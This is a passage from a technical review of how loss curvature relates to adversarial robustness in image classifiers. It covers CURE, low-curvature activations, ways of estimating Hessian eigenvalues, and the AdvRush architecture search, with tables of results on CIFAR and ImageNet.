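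CURE's robustness is real, though smaller than that of adversarial training. Croce and Hein later tested it independently with AutoAttack and measured accuracy under attack of 38.5% for the WideResNet and 33.7% for the ResNet-18, 2.9 and 2.6 points below the published figures. In the same test, an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0 points, while eight other models lost more than 30.

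Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested two reasons for the remaining gap. Adversarial training may affect higher-order bending, which a second-order penalty does not capture, or they may have chosen γ and h badly. They nonetheless concluded that reduced curvature drives the success of adversarial training.

CURE shows that a network can become fairly robust without training on adversarial images, but it doesn't show that lower curvature was the cause. In a two-class ReLU network at a given confidence, curvature is proportional to the squared gradient norm, so the easiest way to reduce a curvature penalty may be to shrink the gradient.

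### Lowering curvature but not the slope

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, separated curvature from slope by dividing the Hessian norm (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) by the gradient norm. Multiplying a loss by ten leaves this normalised curvature unchanged. To lower it, they gave a ResNet-18 smooth activation functions with adjustable sharpness, limited how much each layer could amplify its input, and penalised both the sharpness and the amplification during training.

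They compared this network with several others on CIFAR-100, using PGD attacks with perturbations of Euclidean length at most 0.1. Every network had a clean accuracy of about 77%.

| Training | Mean gradient norm | Mean Hessian norm | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.7 | 6,062 | 37.6% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 61.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 61.3% |
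| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 63.4% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64.7% |

The low-curvature network had 81% less curvature than the normal one and gained about two points of robust accuracy. CURE left almost as much curvature as the low-curvature network, but it more than halved the slope and gained 24 points. A plain gradient penalty, which has no curvature term, matched CURE on slope and robust accuracy. Most of CURE's benefit in this experiment probably came from reducing the slope.

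Curvature mattered once the gradient was small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty cut the Hessian norm by a factor of five, and robust accuracy rose by 2.3 points even though the mean gradient norm increased slightly. With perturbations twice as long, the gain was 4.6 points. The quadratic approximation predicts this pattern because curvature has a larger effect over longer distances.

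The average Hessian norms are hard to interpret. Putting them into the distance formula, with a margin of 0.5 and full alignment, gives a rough distance of 0.010 for the normal network and 0.016 for the low-curvature one. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 should then fool both networks on nearly every image, yet each stayed correct on more than a third of them. A minority of images with very high curvature may dominate the averages. The normal network also used an activation function that closely imitates ReLU, so very sharp kinks can raise its Hessian norm even though they matter little over the length of an attack. The two-point gain may therefore understate the value of lowering curvature over a longer distance.

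Evidence from other curvature penalties is mixed. In preliminary tests on MNIST and FMNIST, two datasets of small greyscale images, Mustafa and colleagues found that penalising large Hessian eigenvalues could beat penalising the gradient. *SOAR* (2020) trained on a second-order approximation of the worst-case loss and reported large gains, but its conclusion lists vulnerability to AutoAttack as the main open problem, so those gains are weak evidence.

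*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) has fared better. Its penalty measures how far the loss departs from a linear function within the perturbation limit, so it covers a region around each image. Croce and Hein measured 52.84% robust accuracy for its CIFAR-10 network, almost the same as the 52.81% originally reported. It was the only one of their 49 deterministic models whose robust accuracy was not lower than reported.

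### Flat at the image, curved nearby

The region around an image also mattered in a much larger experiment. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet with a penalty on the gradient at clean images. The model kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training with three-step PGD. Training with the penalty took about 63% as much time per batch as adversarial training.

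They then looked for a difference in curvature that could explain the gap. Both networks had a mean gradient norm of 0.31. The adversarially trained network was the more robust of the two, but its normalised curvature was slightly higher, at 2.17 against 2.15. Its unnormalised Hessian norm was slightly lower, at 0.75 against 0.79. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between images, so they are best treated as a tie. Both networks were far flatter than the normally trained one, whose mean Hessian norm was about a million, but curvature at the clean image did not explain the 4.5-point gap between them.

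The difference appeared when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images gradually towards their adversarial versions and measured the loss along the way. A short distance from the clean image, the gradient-penalised network became markedly more curved than the adversarially trained one, and its slope and loss rose faster. Its average departure from linearity across random points within the perturbation limit was also more than twice as large. They suggest that it had overfitted to the clean images, where the penalty applied. A proxy that measures curvature only at the clean image would also miss this difference.

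In a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the gradient penalty gave a variant of ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 39.6% under AutoAttack, and adversarial training gave it 42.1%. CURE, which penalises curvature, gave ResNet-18 33.7% under the same attack and limit. The comparison with CURE is not fair, because the gradient-penalised network trained for 300 epochs and CURE fine-tuned for only 20, but it gives no sign that penalising curvature works better than penalising the gradient.

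### A quadratic bound as the training loss

A newer method reduces curvature without penalising the input Hessian at all. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replaced the usual adversarial training loss with an upper bound on it. Write f(x) for the list of class scores and Δ for the change in those scores when the attacker adds a perturbation δ. Seen as a function of the scores, the loss is convex, and its curvature is at most ½ whatever the network. This gives

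$$\ell\big(f(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; \ell\big(f(x)\big) + \Delta^\top \nabla_f\, \ell\big(f(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|^2$$

Training generates δ with an existing attack and then minimises the right-hand side. The ½ is an upper bound on the Hessian with respect to the class scores. You and Lee also averaged the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and this average was generally smaller for networks trained on the bound.

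Robustness usually improved too. On a ResNet-18 at 8/255, using the bound throughout training raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.3% to 49.9% with ten-step PGD training. With N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds strong noise to the image, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.0%. But with FGSM-RS, which starts a one-step attack from a random point, it fell from 43.3% to 38.5%. You and Lee attribute this drop to the poor adversarial examples that FGSM-RS produces, since a smoother loss around them may not help. On a larger WideResNet, using the bound with FGSM-RS raised accuracy from 45.2% to 46.7%.

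These eigenvalue measurements are further evidence that curvature and robustness are correlated, but they are little evidence that lowering curvature causes robustness, because the term ¼‖Δ‖² directly penalises any change in the scores under attack. That penalty would make a network more robust even if curvature had no effect of its own.

### Changing the activation function

All these methods mainly act on the weights. An architecture search chooses the design, and the activation function is the part of the design with the most obvious connection to curvature. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, derived that connection for a two-layer network with a single output score,

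$$f(x) = w_2^\top \sigma(W_1 x)$$

where W₁ holds the weights of the hidden units, w₂ holds the output weights and σ is the activation function. Differentiating once gives the gradient, W₁ᵀ(σ′(W₁x) ⊙ w₂), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Differentiating again gives

$$\nabla_x^2 f = W_1^\top\, \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\, W_1$$

If the weights stay fixed, halving σ″ everywhere halves every eigenvalue, but training can undo this by increasing the weights. With one hidden unit, the only non-zero eigenvalue is w₂σ″‖w₁‖², so the original curvature returns if the input weights w₁ grow by 41%. The formula also omits the curvature from the log loss, which is the only curvature a ReLU network has near most images.

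Singla and colleagues found that, among adversarially trained ResNet-18s with smooth activations, sharper activations went with a larger λmax of the input Hessian. The relationship with robustness was less simple, and they did not claim to prove that flatter activations always give more robust networks. They varied the sharpness of one activation function, x·sigmoid(βx), whose largest second derivative is β/2, and attacked the trained CIFAR-10 networks with twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

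| β | Largest second derivative | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |

Consistent with the paper's title, low curvature shrank the gap between training and test accuracy from 38.6 points to 1.8, but it did so by lowering accuracy on the training images. The activation with the highest curvature had the best test accuracy, which is the measure that matters for robustness.

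On CIFAR-100, where overfitting was more severe, flatter activations did help at the end of training. SiLU (β = 1 in the table) reached 24.3%, compared with 18.8% for ReLU. With early stopping, the advantage disappeared, and SiLU reached 25.8% and ReLU 25.9%.

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the largest second derivative over a much wider range, up to 50, in three families of smooth activations, including the one in the table. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose with the largest second derivative at first, peaked when it was between 4 and 10, and then declined. The peak fell in the same range for two network sizes, three methods of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best value in the table, 5, is also in that range.

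At a value of 7, a ResNet-18 reached 54.5% to 54.8% robust accuracy with their three activations, compared with 51.4% with ReLU. They trained each setting only once, so the exact edges of the range are uncertain. Sharpness also does not reliably rank unrelated functions by robustness. Of the four standard smooth activations they tested, ELU had the largest second derivative (1.0) but the lowest robust accuracy (43.1%).

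Yu and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. An activation that is too flat makes the network nearly linear and limits what it can learn, while one that is too sharp makes the loss sharper. To support the second claim, they measured only the diagonal of the weight Hessian, which gives the curvature along each weight separately, and found that it was smallest in the same range of 4 to 10. They measured this on normally trained networks, although the robustness results come from adversarially trained ones. It is unknown whether the input Hessian is also smallest in that range.

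### From better weights to better designs

These experiments are good evidence that, for a fixed design, training for a flatter and gentler loss produces real robustness. They are weaker evidence for the effect of curvature alone, which contributed a few points on CIFAR-100. Architecture search also requires that, among many designs trained the same way, those that end up with lower curvature are more robust.

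The activation results give reason to doubt that lowering curvature raises robustness. A search that only minimised curvature would probably have chosen β = 0.5, the least robust network in the table. That network also had the lowest clean accuracy, at 73.6%, compared with 83.6% for β = 10. A network can have a flat loss because it is too limited to fit the data, so a search that uses curvature as a proxy also needs to check accuracy.

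How much a design improves robustness also depends on how the network is trained. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ReLU and again with GELU, a smooth activation. Switching to GELU raised AutoAttack accuracy from 6.8% to 30.0% with the gradient penalty, but only from 31.6% to 32.6% with adversarial training. Similarly, the NAS-Bench-201 designs ranked differently after normal and adversarial training.

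It is also unknown how much curvature differs between architectures that have both undergone normal training. Hessian norms differed between normal and robust training by a factor of 12 on CIFAR-100 and about a million on ImageNet, but two normally trained architectures may differ far less. In the CURE experiment, both the ResNet-18 and the WideResNet had a robust accuracy of 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 8/255 before fine-tuning. A search among normally trained networks could therefore find one with lower curvature and gain no measurable robustness at that limit.

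## How is curvature measured without building the whole Hessian?

If normally trained architectures differ only slightly in curvature, a search needs a measurement precise enough to tell them apart and fast enough to repeat for every candidate. Computing the whole Hessian is too slow. For one CIFAR-10 image, the matrix has 3,072 columns, and each column takes about one gradient computation. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its Hessian has about 23 billion entries. Researchers usually multiply the Hessian by a few well-chosen vectors without building the matrix, then work out its large eigenvalues from the results.

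### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves in the direction v. In the two-pixel example, the gradient was (4x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + 4x₂). Raising x₁ by 1 changes it by (4, 2), which is exactly H times (1, 0). Two gradients are therefore enough to multiply by H, even if nobody has computed any of its entries:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hv)-\nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

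The step size h sets how far apart the two points are where the gradients are taken. For a quadratic loss, the formula is exact at any h. For other smooth losses, it gives the average of Hv along the line from x to x + hv, which approaches the value at x as h shrinks. But if h is too small, the two gradients match in most of their digits, and the rounding error is large relative to their difference.

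Automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation, avoids both problems. The product gᵀv is a single number that depends on the image. Differentiating it with respect to the image, with v fixed, gives Hv exactly. For v = (1, 0), the number is 4x₁ + 2x₂, and its gradient is again (4, 2). Mustafa and colleagues use an algorithm of this kind that Pearlmutter published in 1994. It requires the same order of computation as ordinary backpropagation. As a rule of thumb, one exact product takes about as long as two gradients.

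### Power iteration

To find the most curved direction, power iteration starts from a random vector v of length 1, computes Hv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats with the result. The table shows four rounds starting from (1, 0) on the two-pixel Hessian, whose largest eigenvalue is 6.

| Round | Direction v | Length of Hv | vᵀHv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 4.472 | 4.000 |
| 2 | (0.894, 0.447) | 5.727 | 5.600 |
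| 3 | (0.781, 0.625) | 5.967 | 5.951 |
| 4 | (0.733, 0.680) | 5.996 | 5.995 |

The starting vector is an equal mixture of the two eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each multiplication scales the (1, 1) part by six and the (1, −1) part by two, so the ratio of the first to the second triples each time and reaches 81 to 1 after four multiplications. Convergence is slower when the two largest eigenvalues are close together, but in that case either one is nearly the right answer.

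Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. On a matrix with eigenvalues 6 and −8, it would find −8, but the minus sign would appear only in vᵀHv. This doesn't affect the exact Hessian of a ReLU network, which has no negative eigenvalues, but it can affect networks with smooth activations.

Mustafa and colleagues used a close variant of power iteration to train against large eigenvalues. They start from a random v and take ten steps, which they found enough for a reasonable approximation. Each step adds 0.1 times the gradient of ‖Hv‖ with respect to v, then rescales v. Because the 0.1 is fixed, progress depends on the scale of the matrix, whereas plain power iteration takes the same path at any scale. On the two-pixel Hessian, v quickly approaches (1, 1), but if every entry of the matrix were a hundred times smaller, ten steps would barely change v.

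### The Lanczos algorithm

The Lanczos algorithm usually estimates the Hessian's largest eigenvalues more accurately than power iteration from the same number of Hessian-vector products, because it keeps the earlier vectors that power iteration discards.

The Lanczos method starts from a unit vector q₁ and computes Hq₁. The component of Hq₁ along q₁ is α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁. Subtracting it leaves a vector orthogonal to q₁, whose length is β₁ and whose direction becomes q₂. Later rounds do the same, but subtract the components along both the current vector and the previous one. After k rounds, the α's and β's form a small k × k matrix, with the α's on the diagonal and the β's directly above and below it. Its largest eigenvalues approximate those of H, and a standard eigenvalue routine finds them almost instantly.

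For the two-pixel Hessian H and q₁ = (1, 0), the product Hq₁ is (4, 2), so α₁ = 4, the remainder is (0, 2), β₁ = 2 and q₂ = (0, 1). The next product, Hq₂, is (2, 4), so α₂ = 4. The small matrix has rows (4, 2) and (2, 4). It equals H, so two products are enough to find both eigenvalues exactly. With 3,072 pixel values, the small matrix gives only an approximation, but its estimates of the extreme eigenvalues usually become accurate first. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular and can make one eigenvalue appear several times, so careful implementations make the vectors perpendicular again as they go.

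*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) runs Lanczos on the input Hessian of a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It does this to detect tampering with the training data, which can leave a trace in the most curved direction, but the same computation would also work for a robustness study.

### Random vectors and the Frobenius norm

CURE's ideal penalty, the sum of the squared eigenvalues, is also the sum of the squares of all the entries of H, known as the squared Frobenius norm, ‖H‖F². Random vectors can estimate it:

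$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2 = \|H\|_F^2$$

The identity holds because the components of z along the eigenvectors of H, written c₁, c₂ and so on, are independent standard normal draws, just like the entries of z. Each cᵢ² therefore averages 1. Multiplying z by H scales each component by its eigenvalue λᵢ, so ‖Hz‖² is the sum of λᵢ²cᵢ², and its average is the sum of λᵢ².

One draw is a poor estimate. For the two-pixel Hessian it equals 36c₁² + 4c₂², which averages 40 but has a standard deviation of 51. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to about 5. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 draws per image and averaged over 1,000 images, so sampling noise should be negligible in their curves.

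Mok and colleagues incorrectly write the identity without the squares, as ‖H‖F = E‖Hz‖. The average length of Hz is always smaller than the Frobenius norm, by about 20% when H has a single non-zero eigenvalue and by less when it has several. The error has no practical effect on AdvRush, because they use a single product instead of computing the average.

### One product along the sign of the gradient

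That single product is the shortcut most relevant to architecture search. CURE introduced it as a training penalty and AdvRush took it over. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, built it into a score for untrained networks and present it as an approximation of the largest eigenvalue:

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \left\|\frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz)-\nabla \ell(x)}{h}\right\|$$

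As in CURE, z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. With the exact product Hz in place of the difference, the right-hand side is a lower bound. Since z has length 1, the squares of its components cᵢ along the eigenvectors add up to 1. So ‖Hz‖² = Σ λᵢ²cᵢ² is a weighted average of the squared eigenvalues and cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only if z lies entirely along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute value.

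How loose the bound is depends on where the image happens to sit. The two-pixel loss has the same Hessian everywhere, with a largest eigenvalue of 6. The shortcut gives a different reading at each of these three points:

| Image | Gradient | Direction z | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4, 2) | (0.707, 0.707) | 6.00 |
| (1, −0.5) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 4.47 |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0.707, −0.707) | 2.00 |

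On real images the gradient is a far better choice than a random direction, but its measured alignment with the most curved direction was only 0.43 for a normally trained network. A Hessian-vector product along that network's gradient is therefore only guaranteed to reach 43% of λmax. Taking the gradient's sign also changes the direction. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, the gradient and its sign vector would be about 37 degrees apart, so the measured curvature could be 20% too low even if the gradient were perfectly aligned.

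Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the sign of the gradient because they were defending against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Using the gradient itself gave almost identical results. They also found that as CURE fine-tuning reduced ‖Hz‖ on a ResNet-18, the Hessian's Frobenius norm fell too. This supports using ‖Hz‖ to track curvature in one network during training. Comparing architectures is harder, since one can have a low ‖Hz‖ either because its loss curves less or because its gradient points away from the direction of greatest curvature.

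### What the Hessian of a ReLU network contains

Deriving the formula given earlier for this Hessian shows why the choice of h matters so much. Near almost any image, a ReLU network's class scores are linear in the pixel values. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the class scores. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so J has ten rows and 3,072 columns. Moving the image by a small r changes the scores by exactly Jr.

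The cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, minus the correct class's score. Its derivative with respect to each score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. Writing p for the list of probabilities and e for a list with 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the image:

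$$\nabla \ell(x) = J^\top (p - e)$$

The Hessian is the rate of change of this gradient. Within one linear region J is constant and e never changes, so only p can vary. When score j rises, probability k changes at the rate −pₖpⱼ, or pₖ(1 − pₖ) if j and k are the same class. These rates form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, so a small movement r changes the gradient by Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jr. The matrix multiplying r is the Hessian, and it matches the earlier formula with J in place of Wᵀ.

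For a smooth network, the Hessian would have another term containing the second derivatives of the scores. Granziol gives the equivalent split for squared loss, where the part built only from first derivatives is the Gauss–Newton term. In a ReLU network, the Hessian consists of only that part.

For a direction v, the list Jv gives the rate at which each class score rises along v. The curvature along v, vᵀHv, is the variance of those rates, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. Since a variance can't be negative, neither can the eigenvalues of H. If every score rises at the same rate, the probabilities don't change and the curvature is zero. On CIFAR-10, this means one combination of the ten class scores never contributes, so at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero.

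Because there are only nine non-zero eigenvalues, it is practical to compute them exactly. Ten backward passes, one per class score, give all of J, and the eigenvalues then follow from a 10 × 10 matrix. Having only nine also means that λmax is at least a third of the Frobenius norm, so the random-vector estimate gives λmax to within a factor of three.

The drawback of this formula is that the Hessian at a given image depends only on the slopes of the scores and the predicted probabilities there, so it misses any kinks in the scores further out. The factor p(1 − p) in the two-class curvature is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but 0.0099 at 0.99. A confident network's loss can therefore look nearly flat at the image even when its scores are steep.

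Computing more Hessian-vector products doesn't capture the bending at ReLU kinks, because automatic differentiation gives each ReLU a second derivative of zero. The penalty of Mustafa and colleagues uses the Hessian of the score differences rather than of the loss, so it would be zero for a ReLU network at almost every image.

### What the step size means

Two gradients a finite distance apart can detect the kinks between them. Let J′ and p′ be the Jacobian and the probabilities at x + hz. Subtracting the two gradients gives, for any h,

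$$\nabla \ell(x+hz)-\nabla \ell(x) = J^\top(p'-p) + (J'-J)^\top(p'-e)$$

The term with p′ − p comes from the changing probabilities and is the only one the exact Hessian captures. The term with J′ − J is zero until the step crosses into another linear region, which is why CURE uses a finite step.

The measured curvature depends heavily on the step size h, as a loss in one variable shows. Suppose the slope is 1 near the image and jumps to 3 at a distance of 0.5. A step of 0.4 gives a curvature of zero, a step of 0.6 gives 2/0.6, or about 3.3, and a step of 10 gives 0.2. The true second derivative at the image is zero, so the last two estimates exceed λmax there. In other cases, a finite-step estimate can fall below it. The useful estimate is the one taken over a distance the attacker can cover.

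The units of h therefore matter. The direction z has length 1 spread equally over 3,072 pixel values, so the step changes each value by h/√3,072, or about h/55.4. This is 0.027 at h = 1.5 and 0.90 at h = 50. How large these changes are depends on the pixel scale. Programs commonly use a range of 0 to 1, a range of 0 to 255, or standardised values, which are divided by a standard deviation that on CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range. The table converts each case to the units of the usual limit, 8/255.

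| Scale of the pixel values | Change per value at h = 1.5 | Change per value at h = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6.9/255 | 230/255 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.027/255 | 0.90/255 |
| Standardised | about 1.7/255 | about 58/255 |

For CURE, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs, and they describe the pixel values as running from 0 to 255. On that scale, an h of 1.5 gives a step of about 1/37 of a grey level, some 300 times smaller than the attack they were defending against. Such a small step would defeat their stated purpose of measuring the loss over a larger neighbourhood. On a scale of 0 to 1, the same h gives a step nearly as large as the attack. The 0 to 255 range probably describes the units of the perturbation limit, and the network probably received rescaled images, but the paper does not make this clear.

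Mok and colleagues also set h to 1.5 and give no pixel scale for the search. They attack the finished networks with a limit of 0.031, which is 8/255 on a scale of 0 to 1. Their step is well matched to the attack if the search also used that scale, but it is about a quarter as long if the search used standardised images.

The value of 50 that Feng and colleagues use is harder to defend. They too state no scale for the measurement, but their attack settings imply 0 to 1. On that scale, a mid-grey value of 0.5 would become 1.4 or −0.4, both outside the range of any image. Gradients taken at points this far apart may have little to do with each other, in which case the length of their difference depends mostly on the lengths of the gradients themselves and measures slope rather than curvature.

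Feng and colleagues tested five values of the step size h, from 0.5 to 5,000, on 223 adversarially trained networks. Kendall's tau between their score and robust accuracy was 0.33 every time, and they conclude that the method is insensitive to h. But a measurement of local curvature should change when the step grows ten-thousandfold. Their score multiplies the curvature measurement by a second quantity that does not depend on h, and that quantity may be determining most of the ranking.

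### The cost per measurement

The table compares how many gradient computations these methods and PGD need for a single image. The curvature rows use finite differences and reuse the gradient at the image itself.

| Procedure | Gradients per image |
|---|---|
| One product along the gradient's sign | 2 |
| Seven-step PGD | 7 |
| Power iteration or Lanczos, ten products | 11 |
| Twenty-step PGD | 20 |
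| Hundred-step PGD | 100 |
| Frobenius norm, 100 random vectors | 101 |
| Whole Hessian, column by column | 3,073 |

Measuring curvature can take as much compute as measuring robustness, or more. Ten rounds of power iteration with exact Hessian-vector products take about as long as twenty-step PGD, which directly gives robust accuracy under that attack. Computing the full eigenspectrum for only 100 images by building each Hessian column by column would take about 307,000 gradients, more than the 200,000 needed to attack all 10,000 test images with twenty-step PGD.

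Only the gradient-sign shortcut takes much less compute than PGD, about a tenth as much as twenty-step PGD and less than a third as much as seven-step PGD. Measuring curvature on fewer images saves more compute, but so does running the attack on fewer images. A search that uses the shortcut as a penalty needs more than two gradients per image, because it must also differentiate the curvature estimate with respect to the architecture parameters.

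## How can a search penalise curvature while it runs?

AdvRush, the search method of Mok and colleagues, adds the gradient-sign shortcut to a DARTS supernet as a penalty. This lets curvature influence the choice of operations during the search, without training or attacking individual candidates. For this to work, however, the final network must also have the flatness that the penalty produces in the supernet.

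### Two levels of optimisation

AdvRush splits the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half. It fits the weights θ to one half and the architecture parameters α to the other, which serves as validation data:

$$\min_\alpha \; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\alpha),\alpha\big) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x \ell(x)\big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\alpha)$$

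The penalty is the shortcut's gradient difference, measured on clean validation images with h and z as before. Mok and colleagues omit the division by h and fold it into the penalty's weight, γ. With their settings of h = 1.5 and γ = 0.01, the effective weight on the curvature estimate is therefore hγ = 0.015.

The value of γ sets how much accuracy the search trades for flatness. Suppose that raising one operation's parameter changes the validation loss at a rate of −0.02 and the gradient difference at a rate of 3. At γ = 0.01, the combined objective changes at a rate of −0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01, so gradient descent reduces that operation's share. At γ = 0.001, the rate is −0.017, so the share grows.

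AdvRush applies almost the same penalty as CURE, but only to α rather than to the network's weights, which keep minimising the ordinary loss on clean images. The penalty can therefore flatten the supernet's loss only by changing its mixture of operations, which is what a search for robust designs needs. The theoretical support for the method is weak because the theorem that Mok and colleagues cite compares networks that share one architecture.

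### One update, and why the penalty comes late

Like DARTS, AdvRush alternates between single steps on θ and α instead of solving the inner problem exactly:

```
for epoch = 1 to 60:
    for each pair of 32-image batches (train, val):
        θ ← SGD step on L(θ, α; train)

        J ← L(θ, α; val)
        if epoch > 50:
            g ← input gradient of the loss at val
            z ← sign(g) / length of sign(g)
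            g′ ← input gradient of the loss at val + 1.5 z
            J ← J + 0.01 × length of (g′ − g)
        α ← Adam step on J

keep the two strongest operations at each node
```

In the last step of a penalised update, the program differentiates J with respect to α, and so has to differentiate through both input gradients. This makes a penalised update slower than an ordinary one, but only ten epochs contain penalised updates. If each of those epochs took four times as long as a normal one, the whole search would take 1.5 times as long as it would without the penalty. Gambella and colleagues list no search time for AdvRush in their survey.

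AdvRush runs standard DARTS for the first 50 epochs. Mok and colleagues delay the curvature penalty because they believe the loss landscape of a randomly initialised supernet contains no useful information. This is plausible, and would also be an argument against measuring curvature on any untrained network, but they show no run without the warm-up to support it.

Ten epochs are long enough to change the outcome. They contain about 7,800 updates, and at the chosen learning rate Adam moves each parameter by up to roughly 0.0003 per update. A parameter could rise by about 2.3 in total, which would make its operation's weight about ten times larger relative to an unchanged operation's. In the supernet, the penalty term fell more steeply after epoch 50 than in plain DARTS.

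### Results after identical training

Mok and colleagues built a network of 20 cells from the design they found and trained it and six others with the same settings. PDARTS is a later version of DARTS that searches for accuracy alone. RobNet-free comes from the adversarially trained supernet of Guo and colleagues. RACL, from *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (2020), puts a Lipschitz constraint on the architecture parameters to limit how fast the output can change. The first three accuracy columns give results after 200 epochs of adversarial training with seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10, and the last gives results after 600 epochs of normal training. All attacks have a limit of 8/255.

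| Network | Parameters | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM, normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2M | 84.09% | 45.86% | 43.22% | 50.71% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0M | 85.95% | 50.49% | 47.46% | 45.51% |
| DARTS | 3.3M | 85.17% | 50.45% | 46.79% | 50.56% |
| PDARTS | 3.4M | 85.37% | 51.32% | 48.52% | 54.51% |
| RobNet-free | 5.6M | 85.00% | 52.09% | 48.56% | 36.99% |
| RACL | 3.6M | 84.63% | 50.62% | 47.64% | 52.38% |
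| AdvRush | 4.2M | 87.30% | 53.07% | 50.05% | 55.91% |

AdvRush has the highest accuracy in every column. Under AutoAttack, it leads the other searched designs by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The paper's introduction reports a 3.04% improvement over RobNet-free, but this is a relative figure, and the absolute difference is 1.5 points. Much of this lead is associated with higher clean accuracy. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, AdvRush still classified 57.3% correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 57.1% for RobNet-free.

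Training settings can shift these results by as much as the margins between architectures. When Mok and colleagues raised the weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) from 0.0001 to 0.0005, DARTS gained 2.7 points under twenty-step PGD and PDARTS lost 1.3. RobNet-free fell from second place to fifth. AdvRush stayed first at 54.61%, ahead of DARTS at 53.14%.

The last column of the table deserves less weight than the others. Mok and colleagues attacked the normally trained networks with FGSM alone, because PGD brought their accuracy close to zero. A network that keeps 56% accuracy under FGSM and almost none under PGD must have a loss that bends a lot within 8/255. A higher FGSM score could even indicate more bending, although AdvRush is supposed to find flat designs under normal training.

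### Transfer to other datasets

Mok and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 design adversarially on three other datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. The table gives accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | AdvRush | PDARTS | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 30.15% | 25.83% | 28.67% | 21.44% |
| SVHN | 91.14% | 89.58% | 76.51% | 69.51% |
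| Tiny-ImageNet | 23.58% | 22.74% | 18.06% | 13.94% |

The design stays ahead on all three with anywhere from 7 to 1,000 PGD steps, leading the best competitor by 0.8 to 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet it is no longer the most accurate network on clean images, so its extra robustness there can't be a by-product of clean accuracy.

The SVHN figures look odd. AdvRush's accuracy fell only 5.4 points under attack, and Mok and colleagues suggest that a robust architecture may be enough on an easy dataset. But PDARTS, whose search ignored robustness, also kept almost 90% accuracy under attack. PGD may have failed to find adversarial examples that exist. AutoAttack would have helped to settle this, but Mok and colleagues report only FGSM and PGD outside CIFAR-10.

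### How much of the gain comes from the penalty?

The best test is to run the same search with γ = 0. Mok and colleagues did this and also tried four other strengths. Each row below is a separate search followed by the same adversarial training, except that the last column again shows results after normal training.

| γ | Parameters | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM, normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
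| 0 | – | 84.01% | 52.03% | – | – |
| 0.001 | 4.2M | 85.65% | 52.70% | 49.13% | 47.54% |
| 0.005 | 4.2M | 85.68% | 52.93% | 49.62% | 56.57% |
| 0.01 | 4.2M | 87.30% | 53.07% | 50.04% | 55.91% |
| 0.02 | 3.8M | 83.15% | 53.42% | 49.60% | 48.46% |
| 0.1 | 3.7M | 83.03% | 53.67% | 49.11% | 50.75% |

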